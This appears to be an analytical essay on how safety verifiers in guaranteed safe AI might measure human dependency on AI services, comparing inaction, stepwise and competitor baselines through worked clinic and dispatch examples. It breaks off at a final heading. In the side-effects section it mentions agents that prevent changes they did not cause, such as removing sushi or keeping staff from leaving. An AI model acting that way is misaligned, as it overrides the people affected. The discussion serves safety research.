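# Choosing the baseline for measuring dependency on AI in safety verification

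## What a safety verifier checks and why reliance on AI can count as a cost

Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants must quantify how likely a dangerous failure is. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research approaches that tries to hold artificial intelligence to a similar standard. Its central tool is a verifier, a procedure that proves that an AI system satisfies a written safety specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The specification concerns the system's effects on the world. An effect is the difference between the world in which the system acts and a comparison world, called the baseline. For many harms the baseline is obvious. If a robot arm strikes a worker, the baseline is the arm staying still. The choice is harder for dependency. When people come to rely on an AI service, most of the damage appears only if the service stops, and the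 size of that damage changes with the baseline chosen.

### The three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce that guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world, including what is uncertain. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification within the world model and issues a result that outsiders can audit.

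Formally, the AI system is represented by a policy π, which takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns every pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system passes if the result lies in a permissible set. For example, if ψ were the probability that the system injures somebody within a year, the permissible set might run from 0 to 0.0001.

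A world model lets a verifier check outcomes beyond the software, and even counterfactual questions about what would have happened otherwise. Without one, it can check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a program sorts a list correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification.

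The second demand has a loophole for dependency, because the specification determines what is relevant. If the specification sets no condition on what people can do after the service stops, modellers may leave human skill out of the world model and still meet the definition. One of the paper's worked examples, a medical diagnosis agent, has this gap. Its specification requires precise diagnoses, insight into causes and effective treatment recommendations, and its world model covers the human body and environmental factors, but neither includes the doctors who would have to manage without the agent.

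### What a guarantee claims

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, where there is no quantitative guarantee, to 10, where the proof is short enough for humans to read and check. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, where there is at least a known bound on how much of the space of possible situations a finite run leaves uncovered. But even a level 10 proof shows only that a particular policy satisfies a particular specification in a particular world model.

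Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, set out four conditions that must hold before such a proof can show that a deployed system is safe. The verifier must accept only valid proofs, the mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the formal description must match the deployed system. The proof itself does not establish any of these conditions. The condition on definitions matters most for dependency. Suppose a hospital's specification defines safety as "no patient comes to harm while the service is running". Even with a flawless proof of that statement, the hospital could still be unable to treat anyone on the day the service ends.

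Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that adequate definitions are hard to write. Harm is a vague term with contested edge cases, and a measurable proxy for it may stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it. They argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. They also point out that regulators and the public can inspect and dispute a written specification. That seems a real advantage here, because an informal judgement that a product is "safe to rely on" also depends on a choice of baseline but doesn't state it for outsiders to dispute.

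### Using a service and depending on it

Dependency on an AI service is a matter of fallback capacity, which is how much of a task people and other tools could still do without the service. This differs from use, which is how much of the task the service does. Dalrymple and colleagues do not draw this distinction, and the illustration that follows applies their framework to a question they do not address.

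Suppose two clinics, Northside and Southside, run the same diagnostic system on every patient, and each misses 5 diagnoses in 100. Northside's doctors still practise unaided and would miss 15 in 100 without the system. Southside's doctors have stopped practising unaided and would miss 40. Southside therefore depends on the system far more, although both clinics use it equally. Dependency can also be nearly total when use is slight. For example, staff at a poisons unit might consult an AI system only twice a year but have no other way to identify a rare toxin.

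Dependency is not necessarily bad. Keeping up a skill that nobody needs takes time and money, and a clinic that lets the skill go can spend both on something else. As long as the service runs, Southside may even be the better managed of the two. Dependency does harm only on withdrawal, meaning any loss of the service, whether through failure, shutdown, suspension or the supplier's decision. If withdrawal were impossible, a safety verifier would have little to object to.

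Guaranteed safe AI, however, includes plans for withdrawing a system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is wrong, and disabling it if they appear. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless the system passes verification again. They recognise that sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car in traffic, so they propose a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. A car can pull over, but it is less clear what the safe state would be for Southside, where patients keep arriving and the doctors' skill does not come back at the moment of shutdown. A backup would help there, and count towards the clinic's fallback capacity, only if it could diagnose patients itself rather than just switch the system off in an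 orderly way.

### Why the check needs withdrawal and a comparison world

A verifier that assumes the service continues cannot detect any of this. Let *q* be the share of days on which the service is unavailable in the world model, and let *f* be the number of diagnoses per 100 that the doctors would miss on such a day. With an equal flow of patients each day, the expected number of misses per 100 patients is

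(1 − *q*) × 5 + *q* × *f*.

If the world model assumes that the service always runs, *q* is zero and *f* has no effect on the score. Northside and Southside both score 5, and would even if Southside's doctors lost all their medical knowledge. A stronger proof would only establish the same score with greater certainty.

The world model has to include withdrawal, but an average can still hide its effect. If the service is down on 2% of days, Northside averages 5.2 misses and Southside 5.7, so both pass a limit of 6. A specification needs a separate condition for the days after withdrawal, when Southside misses 40, to show the difference between them.

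Southside's doctors miss 40 diagnoses in 100 after the system is withdrawn, but the verifier still can't judge the system's effect without choosing a baseline for comparison. If the doctors already missed 40 before the system arrived, it has not made them worse, and it prevents 35 misses per 100 patients while it runs. If they used to miss 15, the system appears to have caused 25 of the 40 misses, unless the best diagnosticians would have retired in the meantime anyway.

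A fixed limit, say no more than 30 misses in 100 after the AI is withdrawn, would avoid the comparison. But it would fail a clinic that had always missed more than 30, and pass one whose doctors had slipped from 5 misses to 29. There may be good reasons to want such a limit, but it measures how well the clinic performs rather than the effect of the AI system.

The need for a comparison is already present in the definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues offer as a starting point. On that definition an event causes harm only if some alternative event would have led to a better outcome, and only if the actual outcome falls below a default utility, the level of wellbeing that the modeller takes as normal. For dependency, choosing the alternative event amounts to choosing the baseline. There are three main candidates:

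- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the system done nothing since the start.
- The competitor baseline is the world as it would be had this system stayed out while competitors deployed similar ones.
- The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the system did nothing at the present step, given everything it has already done.

### Dependency as a safety question

Safety researchers have only recently begun to treat dependency on AI as a subject of its own. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Lee and colleagues argued in *Position* that the field has concentrated on making AI outputs match human intentions and regulating generative AI's effects on society, and has neglected the risk of dependence itself. They use the term "AI Lock-In" for a process in which excessive reliance erodes people's skills, makes them less able to function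 independently, and leaves whole systems vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They think this process is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and they expect service disruptions or geopolitical conflict to make it much worse.

This is a position paper that argues through detailed scenarios, ranging from individual loss of skill to failures of national infrastructure. The scenarios can show how one failure might lead to another, but they don't include estimates of how likely withdrawal is or how fast skills decay. The paper's main contribution here is to locate the hazard in reliance itself. A system whose every output is correct can still leave people less prepared to lose it, so checking outputs is not enough. A verifier also needs a comparison to judge whether reliance is "excessive", since it can be excessive only relative to some other arrangement.

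For a verifier, lock-in is best understood as extreme dependency, where ending the service would be very disruptive or is no longer feasible. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) instead uses the word for the irreversible entrenchment of a belief among people and AI systems that defer to one another. In its model, the outcome depends on the number of agents and on how much humans and AI trust each other. When these two factors combined were just above a critical value, the group settled on a false belief in all 15 simulations. Unlike dependency, which causes most of its harm when the AI stops, this kind of lock-in causes its harm while the AI is still running.

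### The state of the programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to put the framework into practice. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The plan's three parts covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One aimed to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid.

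In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would arrive without ARIA's money. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. ARIA then dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it did so because fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end.

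Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, she writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to the newest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is inviting proposals on a rolling basis for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will attack the software.

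The shift probably matters for dependency. Verified security software is narrower than a service that takes over the work of grid operators or hospital staff, and people lose the ability to do a task themselves through the broader kind of service. Ammann still lists energy, transport and healthcare triage as possible applications. She also asks whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions in line with human interests. That concern is close to dependency, though she gives no measure of it.

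Neither the main text of the two ARIA theses nor any of the eight worked examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains a specification that sets a baseline for dependency. Other groups may have written one. The closest example in these documents is a baseline for harm in general. Dalrymple's thesis gives the example of a limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed "if the AI did nothing", and Ammann also refers to a "do-nothing counterfactual". She also describes systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller have a joint certificate. The proof then covers the loss of the main controller, but not the loss of the whole service.

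When applied to dependency, "did nothing" is ambiguous because the inactivity could begin at different times. If the system at Southside had done nothing since it was installed, the doctors would have kept practising, whereas if it does nothing from this morning, they are left with their current skills and miss 40 diagnoses in 100.

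## A formula for dependency cost that leaves the baseline open

The phrase "did nothing" causes less trouble once the comparison world has its own term in a formula. Dependency cost is the shortfall after withdrawal compared with the chosen baseline. Suppose the service ends on date *w*, and let *s* be the time since then. If *B* is output in the baseline world, and *W* is output in the world where people used the service until it ended, the dependency cost is

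*C*(*s*) = *B*(*w* + *s*) − *W*(*w* + *s*).

Output can be any measure of how much of a task gets done, such as correct diagnoses per 100 patients. At Southside, *W* is 60. The cost is therefore 25 if the doctors would otherwise have kept their old skill (*B* = 85) and zero if they would have lost it anyway (*B* = 60).

The formula compares what people can do after a service ends with what they could do in an alternative scenario. The idea of comparing an actual outcome with an alternative one comes from work on harm, but the formula itself does not come from the literature on harm or verification.

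### Six inputs

A verifier can check the cost only after somebody has fixed six inputs:

- The policy π is the system's behaviour. It determines how much of the task staff hand over, and so how much practice they lose.
- The world model *m* predicts how skill fades with disuse and how quickly it returns. It also has to include the withdrawal, after which the system's actions have no effect.
- The withdrawal date *w* is when the service ends. A specification can name one date or cover every date in the service's life. The second seems safer, since users rarely choose when a supplier fails.
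- The horizon *H* is how long after withdrawal the shortfall still counts.
- The baseline determines *B*.
- The permitted limit *L* is the largest shortfall that the specification accepts.

*C*(*s*) must then stay at or below *L* from withdrawal until the horizon. To fit Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the specification would return the probability that the cost exceeds *L* at some point before the horizon. If the world model returns several probability distributions, a cautious verifier would take the highest probability that any of them gives.

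### The dispatch example

An ambulance dispatch centre can illustrate the formula. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and don't estimate how fast real dispatchers lose skill.

The centre's staff handle 100 calls an hour without AI, and they stay at that level for as long as they work alone. An AI service handles 120. Each year of AI use cuts the staff's fallback capacity by 20%, so after *n* years they could handle 100 × 0.8ⁿ calls an hour without the service, or 32.8 after five years. If the centre pauses the service for a year, fallback capacity does not change, because the staff practise the skill they still have but get no retraining. After final withdrawal the centre retrains them, and each year of retraining restores 10 calls an hour until they are back at 100. The permitted limit is a shortfall of 25 calls an hour.

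If the service ends after five years, *W* is 32.8 on the first day. The cost is then within the limit only if baseline output, the number of calls the centre would handle in the comparison world, is no higher than 57.8 an hour.

The horizon and how a specification uses it also matter. With a baseline of 100, the shortfall is 67.2 on the first day and 17.2 after five years of retraining. A specification that checked only the final date of a five-year horizon would pass the centre, even though the shortfall had exceeded 25 until then. Checking every date up to the horizon avoids this.

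### Where each baseline enters the calculation

Baseline output, like the specification's score, must come from some policy running in some world model. The three candidate baselines differ in whether they change the policy or the world model.

| Baseline | Policy in the comparison world | World model in the comparison world |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Do nothing from the start | The original *m* |
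| Stepwise | Follow π until now, then do nothing | The original *m* |
| Competitor | Do nothing from the start | *m* with competitors who deploy similar systems |

For the inaction and stepwise baselines, engineers can rerun the same world model with a different policy. At the dispatch centre, the two policies differ only in the date the AI service stops acting, but the stepwise one starts with whatever skill the staff have left.

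The competitor baseline uses the same do-nothing policy as the inaction baseline but a different world model, which must predict whether a rival would have sold the centre a similar service, when, and how much skill the staff would have lost by using it. Knowing how the original system behaves is not enough to predict any of this.

A careful modeller may already have included competitors in *m*, because they affect the centre's future. Running the do-nothing policy in that model produces the competitor baseline, even if it is labelled inaction in the specification. Two teams could therefore both define the baseline as what would happen "if the system had done nothing" and get different values of *B*. A specification should state whether its comparison world includes competitors. This choice also affects what a proof comparing two worlds must establish.

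### Cost limits and net benefit

A limit on dependency cost restricts how bad things may get after a service is withdrawn, however much good the service did beforehand. A net-benefit test weighs that good against the bad. A service can pass one test and fail the other, so a specification that confuses them may allow something its writers meant to forbid.

The net-benefit test compares the dispatch centre with one where staff work alone and handle 100 calls an hour throughout. One unit is one call an hour kept up for a year, or about 8,760 calls. The AI service gains 20 units a year, so five years of use gain 100 units, or about 876,000 calls.

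If the service then ends, the centre falls 67.2 units short in the first year of recovery, 57.2 in the second, and so on down to 7.2 in the seventh. These losses sum to about 261 units, or nearly 2.3 million calls. Let *p* be the chance that the service ends at that point. The expected loss is 261 × *p*, so the five years' gain covers it only if

*p* < 100 / 261 ≈ 38%.

This assumes each year's retraining raises capacity only at the end of the year. If capacity rose evenly during the year, the losses would sum to 226 and the threshold would be 44%. The calculation also leaves out any gains after the fifth year if the service continues.

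The same sum for other lengths of use gives an odd result:

| Years of use | Fallback capacity (calls an hour) | Total gain (units) | Total loss if the service then ends (units) | Chance of withdrawal at which they balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| 2 | 64 | 40 | 84 | 48% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 60 | 144 | 42% |
| 4 | 41.0 | 80 | 204 | 39% |
| 5 | 32.8 | 100 | 261 | 38% |
| 10 | 10.7 | 200 | 443 | 45% |
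| 30 | 0.1 | 600 | 549 | Gain exceeds loss |

The threshold falls until the fifth year and then rises, because staff who can handle only 10 calls an hour have little capacity left to lose, while the gains keep growing by 20 units a year. The total loss cannot exceed 550 units, because retraining restores full capacity within ten years. The accumulated gain reaches 560 units after 28 years. From then on, the service passes the test even if withdrawal is certain, although the staff could handle less than one call an hour without it.

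A net-benefit test can therefore become more lenient as lock-in deepens. It also gives equal weight to a call gained and a call lost. That is doubtful here, because the extra 20 calls an hour may include many minor ones, whereas a centre that has lost two thirds of its capacity will miss cardiac arrests.

A cost limit has the opposite weakness. The service would fail it even if the AI handled 1,000 calls an hour, as long as the shortfall after withdrawal was more than 25. I expect most regulators would want the limit in a safety specification, perhaps along with a net-benefit test, but neither can replace the other.

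### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

Philosophers have long tried to define harm, and computer scientists have recently expressed their proposals mathematically. These definitions show what choosing *B* involves, because they all require a comparison but differ in how they make it.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted account of harm. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) writes it as three conditions: the event and its outcome actually happened, some alternative to the event would have led to a different outcome, and the person prefers that different outcome.

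The account's result for the dispatch centre depends on which event we assess. If we assess the withdrawal, the alternative is that the service continues at 120 calls an hour, and callers lose 87.2. If we assess the original deployment, the alternative is that the staff kept working alone at 100, and callers lose 67.2.

Treating dependency cost as a consequence of withdrawing the service would make almost any useful service look hazardous. On the first day of use the staff have lost no skill, yet callers would still lose 20 calls an hour if the service ended. That loss is the end of a benefit, and it would occur even at a centre whose staff practised every day. Dependency cost is better understood as a consequence of deploying the service, or of continuing to run it.

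The account has a similar difficulty outside AI. Suppose a man thinks of giving his friend a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, so the decision counts as a harm under the account, although most people would say the man had merely failed to benefit him. The account also has difficulty with losses that somebody else would have caused anyway, a problem central to the competitor baseline.

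### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the comparative idea but let the user of the definition choose what to compare against. The result, which they call a harm query, needs a causal model of the situation, a utility function that scores outcomes for the person affected, and a default action, policy or event. An optional fourth input restricts the comparison to certain causal paths.

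The harm of an action is then the expected value of

max{0, utility under the default action − actual utility}.

The default action can be something other than doing nothing. A researcher testing whether a medicine is harmful might compare it with a placebo. For a claim of negligence, the natural comparison is what a doctor following standard clinical practice would have done. If utility is measured as output, the quantity inside the brackets is the dependency cost, *B* − *W*.

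The zero in the formula matters when there is more than one possible outcome. Suppose half the possible withdrawals leave the dispatch centre 30 calls below the baseline and half leave it 30 above. The average dependency cost is zero, but the expected harm is 15 calls. A specification that limited only the average cost would allow this harm.

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility from an action, compared with the default, always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. They illustrate the difference this makes with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients:

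- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway.
- Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

The two treatments score equally on a net-benefit test because 80% of patients recover under either one, 30 percentage points more than with no treatment. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived, while treatment 2 saves 40% of all patients from dying and kills another 10% who would have survived untreated.

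To separate them, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from expected utility. If we treat the dispatch centre's five years of service and seven years of recovery as a single outcome, the centre ends 161 units behind a staff-only centre with withdrawal and 100 units ahead without it. The break-even chance of withdrawal is 38%, as before, when λ is zero. It falls to 24% when λ is 1, because harm then counts double.

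Giving up a little benefit can sometimes avoid a lot of harm. Richens and colleagues used a published statistical model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole to calculate the expected harm at each dose, compared with no drug. They found that a dose lower than the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. This result comes from one model of one drug, so it doesn't show that AI services have the same trade-off, but it is a reason to check whether slightly less use would preserve much more fallback capacity.

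Outcomes alone don't determine any of these quantities. In the treatment example, 20% of patients die under either treatment, so from recovery rates we could conclude only that the treatment killed between none and 20% of them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove a related result about AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They define a decision's harm relative to a baseline decision, and show that someone who observes only a system's behaviour can bound the harm its internal model predicts, but generally can't determine the exact figure. Similarly, the dispatch centre's records would show 120 calls an hour whether the staff's fallback capacity was 100 or 32.8, so the verifier must get both *B* and *W* from the world model.

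### Harm compared with a default utility

Dalrymple and colleagues adopt a definition of harm that uses a default utility, as do Beckers and colleagues, and Halpern is an author of both papers. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Harm requires that the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default and that some alternative event would have caused a better outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this definition to be considerably difficult to apply in a complex world model.

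Beckers and colleagues define causation more broadly than a test of what would have happened otherwise. Their definition lets the modeller hold some facts fixed, so an event can count as the cause of a loss even when a second event would otherwise have caused it. They add a third condition for what they call strict harm: the alternative would not actually have left the person worse off.

Now take the dispatch centre on the day after it loses the service, when it handles 32.8 calls an hour. For simplicity, leave utilities in calls an hour and don't rescale them. The second condition holds whether the event is the deployment or the withdrawal, since callers would have got 100 calls an hour without the deployment and 120 without the withdrawal. Everything then depends on the default:

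- If the default is 100, the centre is far below it, and the event is a harm.
- If the default is 30, the centre is still above it, and there is no harm.

The staff, the software and the missed calls are the same in both cases. With a default of 30, the verifier would record no harm over five years as fallback capacity fell from 100 to 32.8. One more year of use would lower capacity to 26.2, which would count as harm under the same definition.

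Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength. Their example is a customer who leaves a waiter no tip. They think it reasonable to treat receiving a tip as the default in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is to receive none, and the waiter is not harmed. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default, and accept that reasonable people may disagree.

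That is a fair description of how people talk about harm. It is more of a problem for a safety verifier, because the supplier may write the specification that governs its own product. A supplier that chose 30 could obtain a valid proof that its service never harms callers within five years.

The result also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its driver. The manufacturer compares swerving only with doing nothing, which would have been worse. The driver adds a third option, in which the car warns him and he steers clear. The swerve is harmful on both lists, but strictly harmful only on the driver's.

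A supplier of dispatch software could leave out alternatives in the same way. Suppose most of the experienced staff were about to leave, so the centre would have dropped to 20 calls an hour without the AI service. If the only alternative in the model is never to deploy, deployment did no harm, because 32.8 is better than 20. But perhaps the centre could have deployed the service and kept capacity at 60 by having staff answer some calls unaided each week. If the model includes that option and the default is above 32.8, deploying without this practice counts as a harm.

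### Which kind of default works better

Beckers and colleagues object to defining harm relative to a default action, because under such a definition anyone who takes the default action can never cause harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If standard treatment is the default action, the definition implies that the doctor did not harm the patient, although the doctor did so by accident.

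Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and that using it doesn't imply moral approval. To find out whether the medicine hurt the patient, they say, one should compare it with no treatment, which reveals the harm. I find this convincing as a defence of the mathematics, but it leaves the choice of default entirely to whoever asks the question.

They also raise an objection to default utilities. Suppose a thief takes money from a man who has one dollar in the bank, and a colleague then gives him back the full amount. If the default is that the man has his one dollar, he ends up at the default, so the theft does not count as harm under the definition. Avoiding that result would require setting the default higher than anything he could have expected.

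This matters for dependency because other people often step in when a service fails. Suppose a neighbouring dispatch centre takes over 67.2 calls an hour after the withdrawal. The two centres together now answer 100 calls an hour, so with a default of 100 the callers have suffered no harm. That may be right for the callers, but the first centre's staff have still lost two thirds of their capacity, and the neighbour has less to spare for its own emergencies. A specification could catch this by measuring each centre's output separately.

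Harm can also be difficult to compute. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general under their definition, but they expect realistic models to have few enough variables for a computer to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues doubt this because even their simple drug model allows a continuous range of doses and outcomes. World models for AI services will probably be even larger.

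### What would happen and what people are owed

So far the baseline has mostly been descriptive, meaning a prediction of what would have happened in the comparison world, for example that the staff would have kept handling 100 calls an hour. A normative baseline is what people are entitled to, whether or not they would have got it.

Both kinds appear in the work on harm. Richens and colleagues vary the golf clubs example so that the person keeping the clubs is a shop clerk and the customer has already paid for them. The clerk owes him the clubs, so the right comparison is the world where she hands them over, even if she was never likely to do so. Beckers and colleagues make a similar change by supposing that a professional golfer has bought his caddy new clubs every season. This case is less clear because the caddy's expectation rests on past behaviour, which is also evidence about what would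 normally happen.

Beckers and colleagues also discuss a dispute over medical AI. A hospital uses a system that is more accurate overall than doctors at detecting brain tumours. It misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had made the diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only relevant comparisons are outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. More accuracy data wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides can accept the same figures and still disagree about what the hospital owed the patient.

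Suppose the law requires the dispatch centre to have enough trained staff to handle 90 calls an hour without AI. With that as the baseline, the dependency cost after five years is 57.2, well above the limit of 25. The figure would be the same even if competitors would have sold the centre an identical service, or if half the staff had been planning to retire, whereas a descriptive baseline would change with each of those facts.

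A normative baseline is useful because it is stable, particularly where every supplier is eroding the same skills and the likely alternative is no better than the actual result. But using it alone may mean blaming a system for a problem the system did not cause. Suppose a centre could handle only 50 calls an hour before it adopted AI and can still handle 50 without it, because its staff kept practising. The centre falls 40 short of the 90 it owes the public, but the AI service did not reduce its capacity.

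The definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues can handle this case because it compares the outcome separately with the default and with the alternatives. If the default utility is the 90 calls owed, the centre falls short of it, which meets the first condition for harm. But the centre would also have been at 50 if it had never deployed the service. The second condition requires a better alternative, so deployment was not a harm. The centre has still broken the law, which is a matter for its funders and inspectors.

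The two kinds of baseline also require different evidence. Modellers can test a descriptive baseline, at least in part, by studying centres that never adopted the service. A normative baseline depends on what callers are owed, which no study can establish, so it seems to belong with the criteria for acceptable risk that Dalrymple and colleagues want society to settle.

The inaction, competitor and stepwise baselines are all descriptive, so a specification that uses one of them defines what people are owed only through the permitted limit. The guarantee this gives depends on the baseline. A permitted loss of 25 calls an hour guarantees callers at least 75 calls an hour after withdrawal if the baseline is 100, but only 15 if the centre would have fallen to 40 in the comparison world.

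## Comparing with a world where the system does nothing

At the dispatch centre, the inaction baseline is a world where the AI has never done anything and staff still handle 100 calls an hour on their own. Any skill staff lose in the AI's first month of service therefore still counts as dependency years later.

The idea comes from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system makes to its surroundings while carrying out a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, train simple software agents whose score at each step is

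task reward − β × deviation from the baseline.

Deviation measures how far the world has moved from the comparison world, and β sets how heavily that counts.

Comparing with the world on the day the system started can lead the system to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change that the agent doesn't cause. Under two of the three measures of deviation they tested, an agent compared with the starting state took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it. With the inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, because the customer eats it in the comparison world too.

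A comparison with installation day would count every dispatcher's retirement against the dispatch service. A system optimised to keep that count low might find ways to stop dispatchers from leaving. The inaction baseline excludes retirements that would have happened even if the system did nothing.

### Never deployed, or present and idle

Researchers use "doing nothing" in two senses. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use as their baseline a world where the AI never turns on. To define this world precisely, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is what one would expect to happen if the gas blocked the signal. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a world where the agent is present from the start but always takes an action that has no effect.

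Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) mention the difference in a footnote in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, noting that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. This matters a good deal for dependency, because people often reorganise as soon as a service is available, however little they use it.

Suppose the dispatch centre closes its training school on the day it signs the contract. The closure alone would cut the staff's capacity by 10% a year, even if the AI never took a call. With the AI in use, the total loss is 20% a year, as before. The two versions then give very different dependency costs, in calls an hour:

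| Years of use | Fallback capacity | Cost if the baseline is "never deployed" | Cost if the baseline is "present but idle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 17 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 67.2 | 26.3 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 89.3 | 24.1 |

With a limit of 25, the service fails in its second year under the first version and in its fifth under the second. By the tenth year the figure in the last column is back within the limit, although the staff could handle only 10.7 calls an hour. The world where the system does nothing has also lost most of its capacity by then, so there is less difference to measure.

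For dependency, "never deployed" seems the better baseline. The school closed because the centre bought the service, even though the software did nothing to close it. A supplier could fairly object that it doesn't control its customers' staffing, but that objection concerns who should pay for the loss. The 20 calls in the first year are lost whoever pays. The idle version may help to settle who should pay, because 10 of those calls are lost to the closure alone.

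The never-deployed version is harder to model. Rerunning the world model with a do-nothing policy gives only the idle version, because everyone in the model still knows that the service is there. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a separate set of transition probabilities for a world with no agent deployed. It calls the value of that world to the designer the baseline value, and uses it as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. A dispatch model would likewise need to model separately how the centre recruits and trains without AI to rely on.

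The baseline also needs to cover how people would respond if the AI failed to start. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people would probably try turning it on again. If a centre's installation failed, its staff would call the supplier, and within a week the "never deployed" world would contain the AI.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *humans get different counterfactuals*, suggests a remedy. The start signal passes through two gates. The first blocks it 1% of the time, and the second blocks it with a much smaller probability, ε. The AI's baseline is the world where the second gate blocks the signal. People cannot tell which gate blocked it, but if ε is one in a million, they can be about 99.99% sure it was the first. A 1% chance of a blocked signal is worth planning for, so people could commit beforehand to carrying on without the AI if that happens.

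Armstrong and Levinstein also propose sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody can see whether it is running and its existence alone has no effect. But a commercial service can't be hidden from the customers who plan around it. The modeller of a dispatch service can stipulate that nobody tries again, but the specification should then state what the centre does instead.

### One year of service and no more

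In the comparison world, the staff stay at 100 calls an hour, so the dependency cost after *n* years is 100 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), as shown in the "never deployed" column above. A limit of 25 allows one year of service, which gives 20, but not two, which give 36. If skill fades smoothly, the service reaches the limit after about 15 months. Pausing the service for a year would not lower the dependency cost unless the centre also retrained its staff, because in this example unaided work preserves skill but does not restore it.

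This running total is the baseline's main strength. The second year removes only another 16 calls an hour, so it would pass a comparison with stopping after the first year. If a rival's product would have eroded the same skill, a comparison with competitors would put the loss at zero. The inaction baseline gives a loss of 36 calls an hour in both cases, which shows how far the centre has moved from being able to cope alone.

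But it would also forbid tools that almost everyone is glad to have. Suppose the clerks in an accounts office can check 100 invoices an hour by hand and 300 with calculators. After some years with calculators, they can check only 50 by hand. Compared with clerks in an office that never bought calculators, they check 50 fewer invoices an hour by hand, which is twice the loss that a limit of 25 would allow. Yet the office has checked 200 more invoices an hour for years, and few people would call the purchase a mistake. Drivers who use satellite navigation and can no longer find their way with a paper map are in a similar position.

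Fallback capacity includes other tools, so a clerk whose calculator breaks loses almost nothing if there is another in the drawer. The limit becomes a problem when it applies to all calculators at once, or when a product has no substitute.

People can lose a skill without being worse off. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) studies mathematical models of people working with AI assistance. In the basic model, assistance replaces effort and skill, but productivity still rises. Productivity falls only under further conditions, for example when assistance reduces people's effort by more than it adds to their output.

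### A real loss and a fixed limit

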